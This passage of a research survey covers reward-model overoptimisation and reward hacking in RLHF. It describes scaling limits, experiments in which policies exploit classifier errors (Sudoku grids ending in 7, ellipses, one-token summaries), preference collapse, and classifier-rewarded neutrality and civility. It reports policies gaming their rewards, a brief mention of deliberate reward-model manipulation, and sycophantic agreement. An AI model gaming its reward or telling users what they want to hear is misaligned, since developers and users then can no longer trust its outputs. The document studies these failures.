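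The gold standard in this experiment was itself a model, built on GPT-3 like the proxies, so they may all rely on the same shortcuts. If they all overrate long answers, the gold score could keep rising after readers have begun to find the answers worse. The researchers also acknowledge that their setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. For prose, actual quality may therefore peak earlier than these curves suggest.

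According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, later work found the same rise and fall across model sizes and training methods, sometimes within the first pass through the training data.

### How much optimisation the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can beat this limit:

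gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they give information about roughly 2pM answers that suit the prompt. The square root and the logarithm appear because the best of N draws from a bell curve lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average. The KL limit works similarly, since a divergence of K allows about as much selection as choosing the best of e^K answers.

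The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so the allowed KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the data raises the limit by only about 0.7. Past that limit, the proxy provides no more information about true quality, and optimisation mostly exploits its errors.

To test the formula, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The pattern also held when random noise changed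 a third of the labels.

Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%, so collecting more labels of the same kind is a slow way to make stronger optimisation safe. But this study has no human judges either, and it selects or reweights answers drawn in advance instead of training a policy.

### Noise, unfamiliar answers and shortcuts

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law covers several kinds of failure, and only some of them make the writing worse.

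The mildest effect is selection for random noise, described in the previous section. The policy improves less than you would expect from the reward, but it doesn't get worse, so Gao and colleagues conclude that such noise can't explain the falling gold scores.

The main proposed cause is that the policy produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may give a far longer answer an even higher score, although the extra length no longer helps. Optimisation pushes the policy towards such answers because they score well.

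Shortcuts such as length can fail even on familiar kinds of text, because the policy can add words without adding information. Gao and colleagues also describe how a policy could deliberately manipulate the reward model, but they considered their 2022 models too weak to do this.

### Reward gaming in controlled experiments

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) produced some of these failures on purpose in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*. They began with Sudoku because a program can check whether a grid is valid. They trained a small classifier on a million labelled grids, including 500 invalid ones that they had marked as valid. These 500 were the only grids that ended in the digit 7.

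The classifier was 99.3% accurate on held-out grids. But when the researchers gave it 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7, it accepted all of them. A policy trained on the classifier's output soon ended about 85% of its grids in 7. The average reward rose above 0.8, while fewer than 15% of the grids were valid. A model trained to imitate the grids marked as valid, including those marked wrongly, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

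This design made the error unusually easy to exploit, because no correct label contradicted it. The researchers also chose the KL penalty that gave the highest reward. Even so, the experiment shows why high test accuracy gives little protection against such errors. The mistake affected 0.05% of the training data, but after optimisation the policy normally produced the behaviour that the mistake rewarded.

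Similar patterns appeared in translation from Chinese to English. Experts had marked the errors in a set of translations, and a classifier learned from these to predict which words were free of error. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as correct. After training on the classifier's scores, the policy put an ellipsis in more than three-quarters of its translations. Its score for overlap with human translations fell from 23.1 to 21.0 at best. In another run, it overused "conduct", writing that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence", and in a third it overused "in accordance with". Pang and colleagues suspect that suppressing one such expression would lead the policy to overuse others, perhaps less obvious ones.

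Two more experiments involved text that was rare or absent in the reward model's training data. In one, a classifier judged whether summaries were faithful to their sources, but none of its training summaries was shorter than seven tokens. The policy learned to write summaries of one or two tokens more than 90% of the time. These avoided false statements because they contained almost no information.

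In the other experiment, researchers trained a German-to-English translation model using BLEURT, a metric learned from human ratings, as the reward. The model's average BLEURT score rose from 63.9 to 65.5, but its translations of the longest passages became increasingly repetitive, even with a strong KL penalty. Very repetitive translations made up only 0.02% of BLEURT's training data, and BLEURT scored them about as high as other translations.

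Writing out the criteria in a rubric doesn't remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics it studied was on things an answer should contain. During training, the share of these criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success rate on criteria about things to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers also became longer and made more incorrect claims, though the study doesn't show that the rubrics' imbalance was the cause. Fairness depends partly on what a writer avoids, such as loaded terms, so a rubric for neutral writing needs enough criteria about what to avoid.

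### When a KL penalty does not help

A KL penalty discourages the model from writing answers that the starting model rarely writes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as its size grows.

Suppose one in every t of a policy's answers gets a score that is t points too high. This adds about one point to the policy's average reward, whatever t is. The table gives the KL divergence needed when the starting model writes such an answer with probability 1/t³ (heavy-tailed) and with probability e^(−t) (not heavy-tailed).

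| Error t | Share of the policy's answers | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With a heavy tail, extra reward requires almost no KL divergence as the errors get larger. The policy can then get a high average reward while writing no better than the starting model. With a light tail, the required divergence does not vanish. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit in their mathematical model.

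Real reward models may well have light tails. The researchers used a public 7-billion-parameter reward model to score 16,000 answers from a Llama 2 chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but found only modest scores, on sequences the chat model would almost never write. Neither test covers every possible text, so rare extreme errors may still exist.

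These results don't fit easily with the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think this is because errors are related to quality. In one of their examples, the reward model is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for middling ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but with enough selection, the highest scores go to middling answers with large errors, and the gain in quality disappears. Something similar could happen with prose if a reward model judges competent, formulaic answers erratically.

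A bounded reward, such as an attribute classifier's probability between 0 and 1, rules out the heavy-tailed failure but still allows shortcuts, as with the Sudoku classifier, whose output had the same bounds.

### How a majority taste crowds out a minority one

Optimisation can also narrow a policy's writing even when the reward model makes no errors. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of two answers, one preferred by 51% of people and the other by 49%. A policy that only maximises reward will always give the majority's choice. They call the extreme form of this bias "preference collapse".

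A KL penalty prevents total collapse, but the policy still doesn't usually match people's preferences. For two answers A and B, and a reward model that has learned the true split, the best policy follows this rule:

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × (odds that people prefer A)^(1/β)

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, so the odds are 1.5. If β is 1 and the starting model writes both answers equally often, the trained policy writes A 60% of the time. If β is still 1 but the starting model already writes A 90% of the time, the trained policy writes A 93% of the time. If the starting model writes both equally often but β is 0.1, the trained policy writes A 98% of the time.

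This makes the bias in the earlier example of political wording worse. Answers scored 0.27 in the left's vocabulary, 0 in neutral wording and −0.27 in the right's vocabulary, although raters on both sides found the neutral answer nearly perfect. If the starting model uses each wording equally often, the optimised model uses the left's vocabulary in 43% of answers when β is 1 and in 93% when β is 0.1.

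*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty only counteracts it. The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model and keeps its answers varied, and *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proposes a separate setting for each.

Xiao and colleagues replaced the penalty with a term that rewards only variety, so that the best policy reproduces the reward model's preferences exactly. Using this term directly made a 1.3-billion-parameter model write gibberish, because so many possible texts are meaningless. A modified version kept the ordinary penalty for texts to which the starting model assigned low probability. On two models, it reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%.

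Matching people's preferences exactly isn't always desirable. If 40% of people prefer a false answer, a policy shouldn't give that answer 40% of the time. Matching is easier to justify when the answers are equally accurate and readers differ in taste.

There is some evidence that models' outputs become less varied in practice, although the cause is unclear. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites a finding that models trained with RLHF can express only a limited range of political views. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the loss of variety to annotators' systematic preference for familiar text. If so, a reward model that learns annotators' choices perfectly will reward conventional prose even before optimisation amplifies the preference. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on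 the model and dataset, outputs can be more varied than the human texts they should resemble.

### When moderate optimisation helps

Training usually improves the writing before overoptimisation sets in. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score rose before it fell. In the stock phrase calculation, most of the benefit of clearer explanations came before the phrase became dominant. Moderate optimisation works best when the desired quality earns a large reward and is already fairly common in the starting model's answers.

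The direction of the reward model's errors matters too. Shapira and colleagues collected factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each one, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As n grew, best-of-n made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. An average over all the questions would hide this difference, which is a reason to check political topics one at a time.

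Accuracy among the best answers matters more as optimisation gets stronger. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 raises the top tenth's share of the best policy's answers from 15% to 63%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Chasing the Tail* that when a reward model ranks the best answers in reverse order, the results can look acceptable at a small KL divergence but collapse as the divergence grows. A reward model that ranks the top 10% correctly but misjudges all the rest comes close to the ideal result at a moderate KL divergence.

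This can help the developer with fairness, because if the top tenth contains no slanted answers, further optimisation won't bring slant back. Prose is harder, because the best answers may differ mainly in how well they are written, and most of the ordinary reward models tested on good writing did little better than guessing. A policy can therefore keep getting fairer after its prose has started to get worse.

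The reward keeps rising, so developers can't use it to find either peak. They have to save copies of the policy during training and ask readers to compare them, with separate questions about fairness and prose. They can also collect new labels on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the same distance d in k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b·d·log k to the final gold score. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that the constants in the reinforcement learning curve stay the same.

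## Experiments that used classifiers to reward neutral or civil writing

Most experiments on overoptimisation use one model to judge another model's writing. A more direct test of the argument is to reward a policy for neutral or civil text and then ask people to judge the result. Few researchers have carried out every step, from collecting the labels to human evaluation. Those who did found that optimising for the proxies usually improved what they measured, and sometimes the prose as well, but that some of the gains came with losses in qualities the proxies didn't measure.

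### Political labels taken from news outlets

In *Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models Through Reinforced Calibration*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) tried to make GPT-2 write politically neutral text. They trained a classifier on about 120,000 articles from ten American news outlets, including Breitbart, Fox News, CNN and NPR. They labeled each article liberal or conservative based on its outlet, without judging articles individually, and took the outlets' leanings from a Pew Research Center survey of news consumption.

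The reward was highest when the classifier couldn't tell which side a text came from. If p is the classifier's probability that the text is conservative, the formula amounts to

reward = −log(max(p, 1 − p))

The reward is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 0.11 when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.01 when p is 0.99. The method applied this reward and a KL penalty while GPT-2 was generating text. A text could get the full reward by treating both sides fairly, but also by avoiding politics or by mixing slanted phrases from both sides.

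To measure the result, the researchers gave GPT-2 prompts containing men's and women's names, American states, and topics such as immigration. A second classifier, trained on the same articles, scored what GPT-2 wrote. Their main measure, "indirect bias", was how much those scores depended on the name, state or topic in the prompt. It fell by 74%, from 1.313 to 0.339. But when 170 crowd workers rated how biased the text was on a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating fell only from 4.72 to 4.25.

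These two results differ partly because they measure different things. A policy that wrote equally liberal text for every prompt would have an indirect bias of zero, but readers would still call it biased. The second classifier also learned from the same outlet labels as the reward, so it probably shared some of the reward's errors.

Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler reward based on lists of 250 typically liberal and 250 typically conservative words. It gave higher scores to words that were far from both lists and about equally far from each. Indirect bias was higher with this reward than with the classifier, at 0.631, but readers' average bias rating was slightly lower, at 4.15. (The paper's text gives 4.25, which would equal the classifier's rating.) Either way, the classifier did clearly better on the indirect bias metric but not in readers' ratings.

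Readers' average rating of the text's readability rose from 4.33 to 4.93 out of 7, even though the reward didn't measure the quality of the prose. Perplexity, an automatic measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, also rose, from 28.7 to 62.5. A developer who relied on it would have concluded that the prose had got worse. But the models used to compute it were trained on GPT-2's original output, so the rise may mostly show that the new text was different.

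### Civil text and the groups it left out

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried to make a language model with 1.4 billion parameters less toxic. They relied mainly on the Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on online comments that people had rated. It estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion.

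The researchers removed documents with high Perspective scores from the training data, and they steered the model's internal state away from toxic text during generation. They also had the model generate up to four continuations of each prompt and kept the first one that a different toxicity classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none scored that low. None of these methods used a classifier as a reward in reinforcement learning, but the last is close to best-of-n, so the study gives some idea of how optimising against such a classifier would turn out.

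The methods worked almost perfectly by Perspective's scores. Without them, the model wrote at least one toxic text in 25 attempts for 44% of harmless prompts. With all three combined, the figure was 1%. It fell to zero when the model wrote without a prompt, and Google DeepMind (2021) concluded that the researchers had reached the limit of what this metric could measure. Perspective's scores also change over time because its developers frequently retrain it. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* warns that studies which reuse old scores to compare methods may have reached wrong conclusions.

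Welbl and colleagues then asked people to rate 300 texts from each version of the model, with at least three raters per text. The raters also generally found versions with lower Perspective scores less toxic. But after the strongest interventions, they judged most of the texts that still scored above 0.75 on Perspective to be harmless.

A classifier can become less reliable as a model's output improves, even if the classifier itself doesn't change. Suppose it flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 10% of the model's texts are toxic, about 17% of the flagged texts are false alarms. If the developer reduces the toxic share to 1%, about 69% of the flagged texts are false alarms, and further optimisation would mostly remove harmless text.

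The false alarms were concentrated on particular subjects. With the strictest filter on the training data, 30.2% of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". The classifier had apparently learned to treat the word as a sign of abuse because it often appears in abusive text.

That filter kept only 22% of the training documents, and the model became worse at predicting text about some groups. Before filtering, it predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well. After filtering, its errors increased more for sentences about women than for those about men, and more for sentences about marginalised ethnic groups than for those about European Americans. The largest increase was for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best.

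The original model already predicted tweets in African American English less well than tweets in the English typical of white Americans, and filtering widened this gap too. Perspective also exaggerated the difference in toxicity between the texts the model wrote in response to each dialect. After filtering, it classified at least one of 25 texts as toxic for 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% of the others. Human raters found little toxicity in either group, with average scores of 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference well within the margin of error.

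Even these measures of prediction error can miss a serious bias. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts a share ε of a model's texts, and each text has n tokens, then filtering raises the loss per token by at most −log(ε)/n. A filter that rejected 95% of texts with 100 tokens would therefore add at most 0.03 to the loss, which was about 3.4 for the sentences about actors. The average loss would barely change even if the rejected texts included every one that mentioned a woman.

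Human ratings wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because raters found texts from the filtered models about as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt as those from the original. A rater can't tell from one acceptable text which subjects the model has stopped writing about, so developers have to check for that separately.

### Rewriting uncivil arguments

Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, trained policies to rewrite arguments from online discussions. The originals were inappropriate because, for example, they were abusive, too emotional or hard to understand. The reward came from a classifier that had learned from 2,191 arguments, each labelled by three people, and from a measure of similarity to the original:

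r(x, y) = α · sim(x, y) + (1 − α) · app(y)

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here x is the original argument, y is the rewrite, and app(y) is the classifier's estimate of how appropriate the rewrite is. The similarity term, sim(x, y), is BERTScore, which compares two texts using a language model's representations of their words. Both scores range from 0 to 1, and α sets the balance between them. The second line subtracts the usual KL penalty.

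Suppose one rewrite keeps the author's point and scores 0.60 for similarity and 0.80 for appropriateness. Another concedes half the argument to the other side and scores 0.40 and 0.98. With α at 0.5, the faithful rewrite gets a slightly higher reward, 0.70 against 0.69. With α at 0, only appropriateness counts, and its reward is lower, 0.80 against 0.98.

The researchers trained four policies from a LLaMA model with about 7 billion parameters, giving appropriateness 40%, 50%, 60% or 100% of the weight in the reward. They also paid five people to rewrite the same 225 test arguments. Fifteen other people then rated every rewrite from 1 to 5 and compared rewrites in pairs, with five raters for each. The table gives the share of arguments that the classifier labeled inappropriate before the rewrite and appropriate after it, followed by the human ratings. The last column is the average rank among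 the six versions, where 1 is best.

| Rewriter | Verdict flipped | Appropriateness | Meaning kept | Fluency | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.1% | 3.22 | 4.17 | 3.40 | 4.32 |
| Policy, 40% appropriateness | 37.3% | 2.70 | 4.75 | 2.89 | 5.15 |
| Policy, 50% appropriateness | 82.7% | 3.15 | 3.38 | 3.34 | 4.01 |
| Policy, 60% appropriateness | 93.3% | 3.50 | 2.96 | 3.77 | 2.43 |
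| Policy, 100% appropriateness | 96.0% | 3.77 | 2.65 | 4.16 | 1.89 |
| Human rewriters | 77.3% | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3.82 | 3.18 |

The policy rewarded only for appropriateness flipped the classification in 96.0% of cases, compared with 77.3% for the human rewriters. People saw a much smaller difference in appropriateness, 3.77 against 3.60. The classifiers that measured the flips were trained on the same set of arguments as the one that supplied the reward, so they probably favoured the policy over the human rewriters, who had written for readers rather than for a classifier.

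Yet people preferred the policy's rewrites overall, ranking them first for 44.9% of the arguments and the human rewrites first for 19.6%. A small but consistent lead in the ratings can win most comparisons, and the policy's rewrites were also more fluent. This is strong evidence that a classifier can work well as a reward, although the raters agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.31.

As in the GPT-2 experiment, the prose improved without any reward for good prose. Its fluency rating rose from 3.40 for the starting model to 4.16. Ordinary readers may find a calm, coherent argument more fluent than an angry one, or the classifier may have learned to penalise muddled writing, since unintelligibility is one of the faults in its training data.

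The rating for how well a rewrite kept the original meaning fell from 4.17 to 2.65. Some raters complained that a rewrite had reversed the author's stance, for instance by changing "not" to "is". Others complained that a rewrite had added counterarguments and concluded that all views deserved consideration. Ziegenbein and colleagues describe such cases as rare and note that short arguments were especially prone to them. The raters judged the rewrites as readers, and an author whose argument had been reversed would presumably have ranked the rewrite last.

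Giving similarity more weight didn't bring the policies up to the human standard. The human rewriters did better than the equally weighted policy on both appropriateness and meaning, so a rewrite could be more civil without losing more of the argument. BERTScore seems to be part of the problem. That policy's rewrites had a higher BERTScore similarity to the originals than the human ones did (0.471 against 0.391), but people found that the human ones kept slightly more of the meaning. A rewrite that replaces one crucial word with its opposite would probably also score high, because nearly all the other words stay the same.

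### Neutral answers from 300 examples

The experiment closest to the gun-control example comes from Google. In *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL*, Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to answer questions on disputed subjects such as the death penalty, gun regulation and the minimum wage. They adapted their standard from Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which asks editors to describe disputes without taking part in them.

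Four writers produced 300 questions and answers, some neutral and some deliberately slanted. They criticised one another's drafts and dropped an example if two rounds of revision didn't settle their disagreements. Three to five annotators then graded each answer from 0 to 5, and the researchers averaged the grades. Annotators agreed closely, with 90% of the grades within one point of the average, though dropping the examples the writers couldn't agree on may have increased this agreement.

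*Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, lists what each range of scores means.

| Average score | Meaning | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Covers one perspective or insults people | 88 |
| Above 1, up to 2 | Blatantly slanted | 20 |
| Between 2 and 3 | Uninformative, or subtly slanted | 20 |
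| 3 to just under 4 | Neutral, but the style could be better | 40 |
| 4 to 5 | Neutral and well written | 132 |

The researchers also labeled an answer "neutral" if its average was at least 3. They call this yes/no label crude because it doesn't distinguish an answer that barely qualifies from an excellent one.

Two features helped recover the distinction. Higher-scoring answers more often contained supportive details, such as facts, examples and historical context, and less often oversimplified the dispute. Hoffmann and colleagues built autoraters for both features and for neutrality.

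The reward model scored one answer at a time and trained on all 300 examples. The paper calls them "rated examples" but doesn't specify whether the model learned to predict the average grades or the yes/no labels. The model separated neutral answers from the rest almost perfectly, scoring 99.3% on a measure where guessing would score 50%. If the researchers measured this on its training examples, the model would do less well on new answers.

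The policy was a model with about 20 billion parameters, and the team trained only a small set of added weights. They first trained it to imitate the 132 best answers, then raised its score from the reward model through reinforcement learning. The test had 1,190 new questions, 890 on the 89 topics in the training data and 300 on 30 other topics. Some invited a slanted reply, such as "Everyone should back up [topic], right?" Every model received a written definition of neutrality with each question. The table gives the autoraters' results, in percent, for the 89 training topics.

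| Method | Neutral | Supportive details | Oversimplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.56 | 36.85 | 58.20 |
| Best of 10 answers from the starting model | 87.08 | 69.78 | 15.84 |
| Reinforcement learning without imitation | 83.60 | 44.38 | 27.30 |
| Imitation of the best answers | 96.85 | 58.31 | 31.24 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 98.99 | 84.94 | 8.31 |

Imitation was the strongest baseline for neutrality, and reinforcement learning improved on it by only about two percentage points. The gains on finer features were much larger, with the share of answers that had supportive details rising from 58.31% to 84.94% and the share that oversimplified falling from 31.24% to 8.31%. The final policy did about as well on unfamiliar topics.

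These results count against the claim that a reward model can only remove gross slant. Best-of-10 is especially informative because it used the reward model to choose among the starting model's own answers, without any training on the best examples. Oversimplification still fell from 58.20% to 15.84%, so the reward model must have scored the fuller answers higher. Richer labels should have this effect if the reward model was trained on the average grades. If it was trained on yes/no labels, it must have picked up the finer qualities some other way, perhaps by giving the excellent answers a higher probability of being neutral.

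However, reinforcement learning needed a good starting point. Without the imitation stage, the trained policy did worse than best-of-10 on all three measures, even though both used the same reward model. The starting model probably wrote too few excellent answers for training to reinforce.

In a version of the experiment that updated all the policy's weights, neutrality fell only from 96.83% on familiar topics to 95.03% on unfamiliar ones, but the share of answers with supportive details fell from 84.05% to 62.91%. A developer who tracked only the yes/no label for neutrality would have missed the larger drop.

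Language models graded all of these answers. The neutrality autorater, which the earlier version of the paper identifies as Gemini 1.5, matched the human label on 95% of the 300 examples. Even with a 5% error rate, it could still distinguish scores of 96.85% and 98.99%, depending on the direction of its errors. Suppose that all 15 errors were slanted answers that it accepted, which would be 12% of the slanted ones. If it also accepted 12% of each policy's slanted answers, the true rates would be about 96.4% and 98.9%, and the final policy would still be ahead.

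Errors that the policy and the autorater share are a bigger concern than random ones. Both came from Google and received almost the same definition of neutrality. A loaded phrase that both treated as neutral would have gone unnoticed. For supportive details and oversimplification, Hoffmann and colleagues show only that the autoraters' results correlate with the human grades on the 300 examples.

Human raters didn't grade the policies' answers. The researchers read five random examples and thought the final policy had a better "style" than their measures captured, but they knew which policy had written each answer. They also warn that the answers contain invented facts. One answer about gerrymandering (drawing electoral districts to favour a party) includes the claim that 18 states have laws against it, which counts as a supportive detail whether or not it is true.

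The definition of neutrality is also open to dispute. Hoffmann and colleagues give a widely held moral position equal standing with peer-reviewed research because they want readers to understand why people hold each view. They left out topics with a scientific consensus, but a reader who wants the evidence weighed might still call some of their neutral answers on gun control falsely balanced.

### Treating both sides alike

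The classifiers described so far judged one text at a time, but unequal treatment may show only when someone compares two answers. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this covert political bias. In its example, a politician's speech was well received but contained controversial claims. A writer can give a different impression of the speech with the same facts by ending the sentence on either the applause or the controversy.

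Their taxonomy has 38 techniques in seven categories:

- information selection, such as leaving out evidence for one side
- framing and emphasis
- linguistic manipulation
- agency and causality, such as blaming one religion itself for harms but blaming only extremists in the case of another
- sourcing and authority
- rhetorical deflection
- epistemic double standards, such as demanding stronger proof from one side.

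To detect these techniques, the researchers gave a model the same request about two subjects with similar roles on opposite sides of politics. The 50 pairs include socialism and capitalism, Obama and Reagan, and gun control and Second Amendment rights. The model had to argue for and against each subject. In one case, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to attack Islam as a whole and offered a narrower critique with more caveats.

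The evaluation has two scores. Sentiment consistency measures whether the two answers in a pair are alike in tone and framing. Helpfulness consistency, despite its name, averages how directly each answer does what the user asked. Phan and colleagues trained for both because a model could score well on the first by hedging about everything, and on the second by writing whatever propaganda the user requested.

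In training, a generative judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, took the place of a classifier. For each topic the researchers generated one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer in advance, to serve as anchors. The judge placed the policy's answer between them on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right). It also gave a helpfulness score from 0 to 2. The reward was

reward = r_bias(b) · r_aux(h)

where b is the bias score and h the helpfulness score. The first factor is largest when b is 3 and falls on both sides. The second is zero for broken text, small for fence-sitting and large for an answer with real substance.

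With invented values that follow this pattern, r_bias might be 1 for a score of 3, 0.5 for 2 or 4, and 0 for 1 or 5, while r_aux might be 0, 0.2 or 1. Multiplying them gives 1 for a balanced, substantial answer, 0.5 for a substantial answer that leans slightly to one side, and 0.2 for a balanced but noncommittal answer. If the researchers had added the two factors instead, broken text with a bias score of 3 would have earned half the maximum. For another set of prompts, they rewarded only helpfulness, on a scale from 0 to 5.

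The policy, Qwen3-14B, trained on about 500 prompts of each type. Its sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness consistency rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. The best of the other models tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4% and 87.6% on the same two measures. On a separate benchmark, which tests whether a model helps both sides or neither with a political request, the trained policy rose from 82% to 98%.

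Prompting alone was less effective. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's public instruction to be even-handed, sentiment consistency rose, but helpfulness consistency fell by about as much.

Tone improved greatly, but some bias remained. The judge graded each pair as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. If those grades count as 100%, 50% and 0%, an average of 61.5% means at least 38.5% of the pairs showed at least slight bias. Subtle differences in framing were evidently harder to remove than refusals and hedging.

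GPT-5.5 graded all these results, so no people labeled political slant or judged the finished policy in this experiment. A different model supplied the reward, which gives some protection against tricks that fool only one judge, and the models ranked the same with other judges. But different language models may place the political middle similarly. Ordinary reward models tend to lean left, and a judge with the same lean could place the middle too far left. The anchors could also shift the midpoint if one is more extreme than the other. Phan and colleagues checked their anchors for this but didn't try any written by people.

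A midpoint may also be the wrong target when the evidence favours one side. Phan and colleagues reply that their method affects only the contested gap between the two framings and preserves positions on which there is consensus. They acknowledge that the training moved the model's own preferences on policy questions towards the centre, which isn't necessarily where a representative group of citizens would end up. Their method doesn't address political bias that emerges gradually over a long conversation.

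### What each proxy caught and missed

The strong reading of the argument's third premise is that training sacrifices what the score omits. These experiments support it only for some qualities. Dropping an author's harshest claims made a rewrite look more appropriate, so the rewrites kept less of the author's meaning. Muddled prose had no such advantage, and in both studies that used a classifier's reward and then asked people, readers found the prose better after training. However, none of the human raters compared competent prose with excellent prose, which is the difference the argument is mainly about.

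| Study | Proxy | What it caught | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Classifier trained on news outlets' leanings | Some political slant, with readers' bias ratings down from 4.72 to 4.25 | The difference between balanced text and text that avoids politics |
| Welbl and colleagues | Toxicity classifiers | Open rudeness, which human raters also saw decline | The harmlessness of much text about minority groups or in their dialects |
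| Ziegenbein and colleagues | Classifier for appropriate arguments, used alone | Incivility, with rewrites that people ranked above human ones | Changes to the author's meaning and stance |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Reward model trained on 300 graded answers | One-sidedness, thin detail and oversimplification, according to autoraters | Invented facts |
| Phan and colleagues | Generative judge with a left and a right anchor | Unequal help and some unequal framing, according to GPT-5.5 | Much of the subtler framing, and any slant in the anchors themselves |

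## Correcting or replacing the reward model

A developer who finds that a reward model scores something too highly or fails to account for it can, roughly from least to most expensive, edit the scores, retrain the model, replace it with a judge model that gives reasons, or collect new labels from people. The cheaper repairs work only on errors the developer can name, and they can introduce new errors.

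### Subtracting a known bias

The repair that takes the least work edits the reward model's internal state each time it scores an answer, without retraining. *One Bias After Another* tests such a method on five public reward models. The method corrects for length in four steps.

1. They collected pairs of answers that differ mainly in length, such as a concise and a verbose correct answer to the same maths question.
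2. They ran every answer through the reward model and recorded its internal state at the end of the text, which is a long list of numbers.
3. They averaged the states for the verbose answers and subtracted the average for the concise ones. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that stands for verbosity.
4. Whenever the reward model scored a new answer, they removed the part of its state h that lies along p:

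h′ = h − α(p·h)p

The product p·h measures how far the state points towards verbosity, and α sets how much of that to remove, with a value of 1 removing all of it.

Most reward models turn the state into a score by multiplying it by a fixed list of weights, w. With α at 1, the correction then amounts to

new score = old score − (w·p)(p·h)

Suppose w·p is 0.3, so the reward model adds 0.3 points for each unit of verbosity. The correction subtracts 0.6 points from an answer with a verbosity of 2 and 2.1 points from one with a verbosity of 7, which removes the longer answer's unearned lead of 1.5 points. If w·p is negative, the reward model lowers scores for verbosity and the same formula adds the points back, so the developer doesn't need to know in advance whether the bias is for or against verbosity.

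This is useful because reward models no longer always favour long answers. For each maths question, the researchers compared a wrong answer with two correct ones, a concise version of about 170 words and a verbose version of about 480. A reward model that ignored length would prefer each correct version to the wrong answer equally often, but none of the five tested did. The oldest, built on DeBERTa, favoured the verbose version. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, penalised length, sometimes so much that they scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The correction narrowed the gap between the two correct versions, whichever one the model favoured.

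The method also reduced a bias against expressing uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. After the correction, they penalised hedging less. They still favoured the direct version when they had ranked the plain answers correctly, but favoured the hedged version when they had ranked them wrongly. All five models also favoured options in certain positions in a list, and the correction clearly reduced this bias in three.

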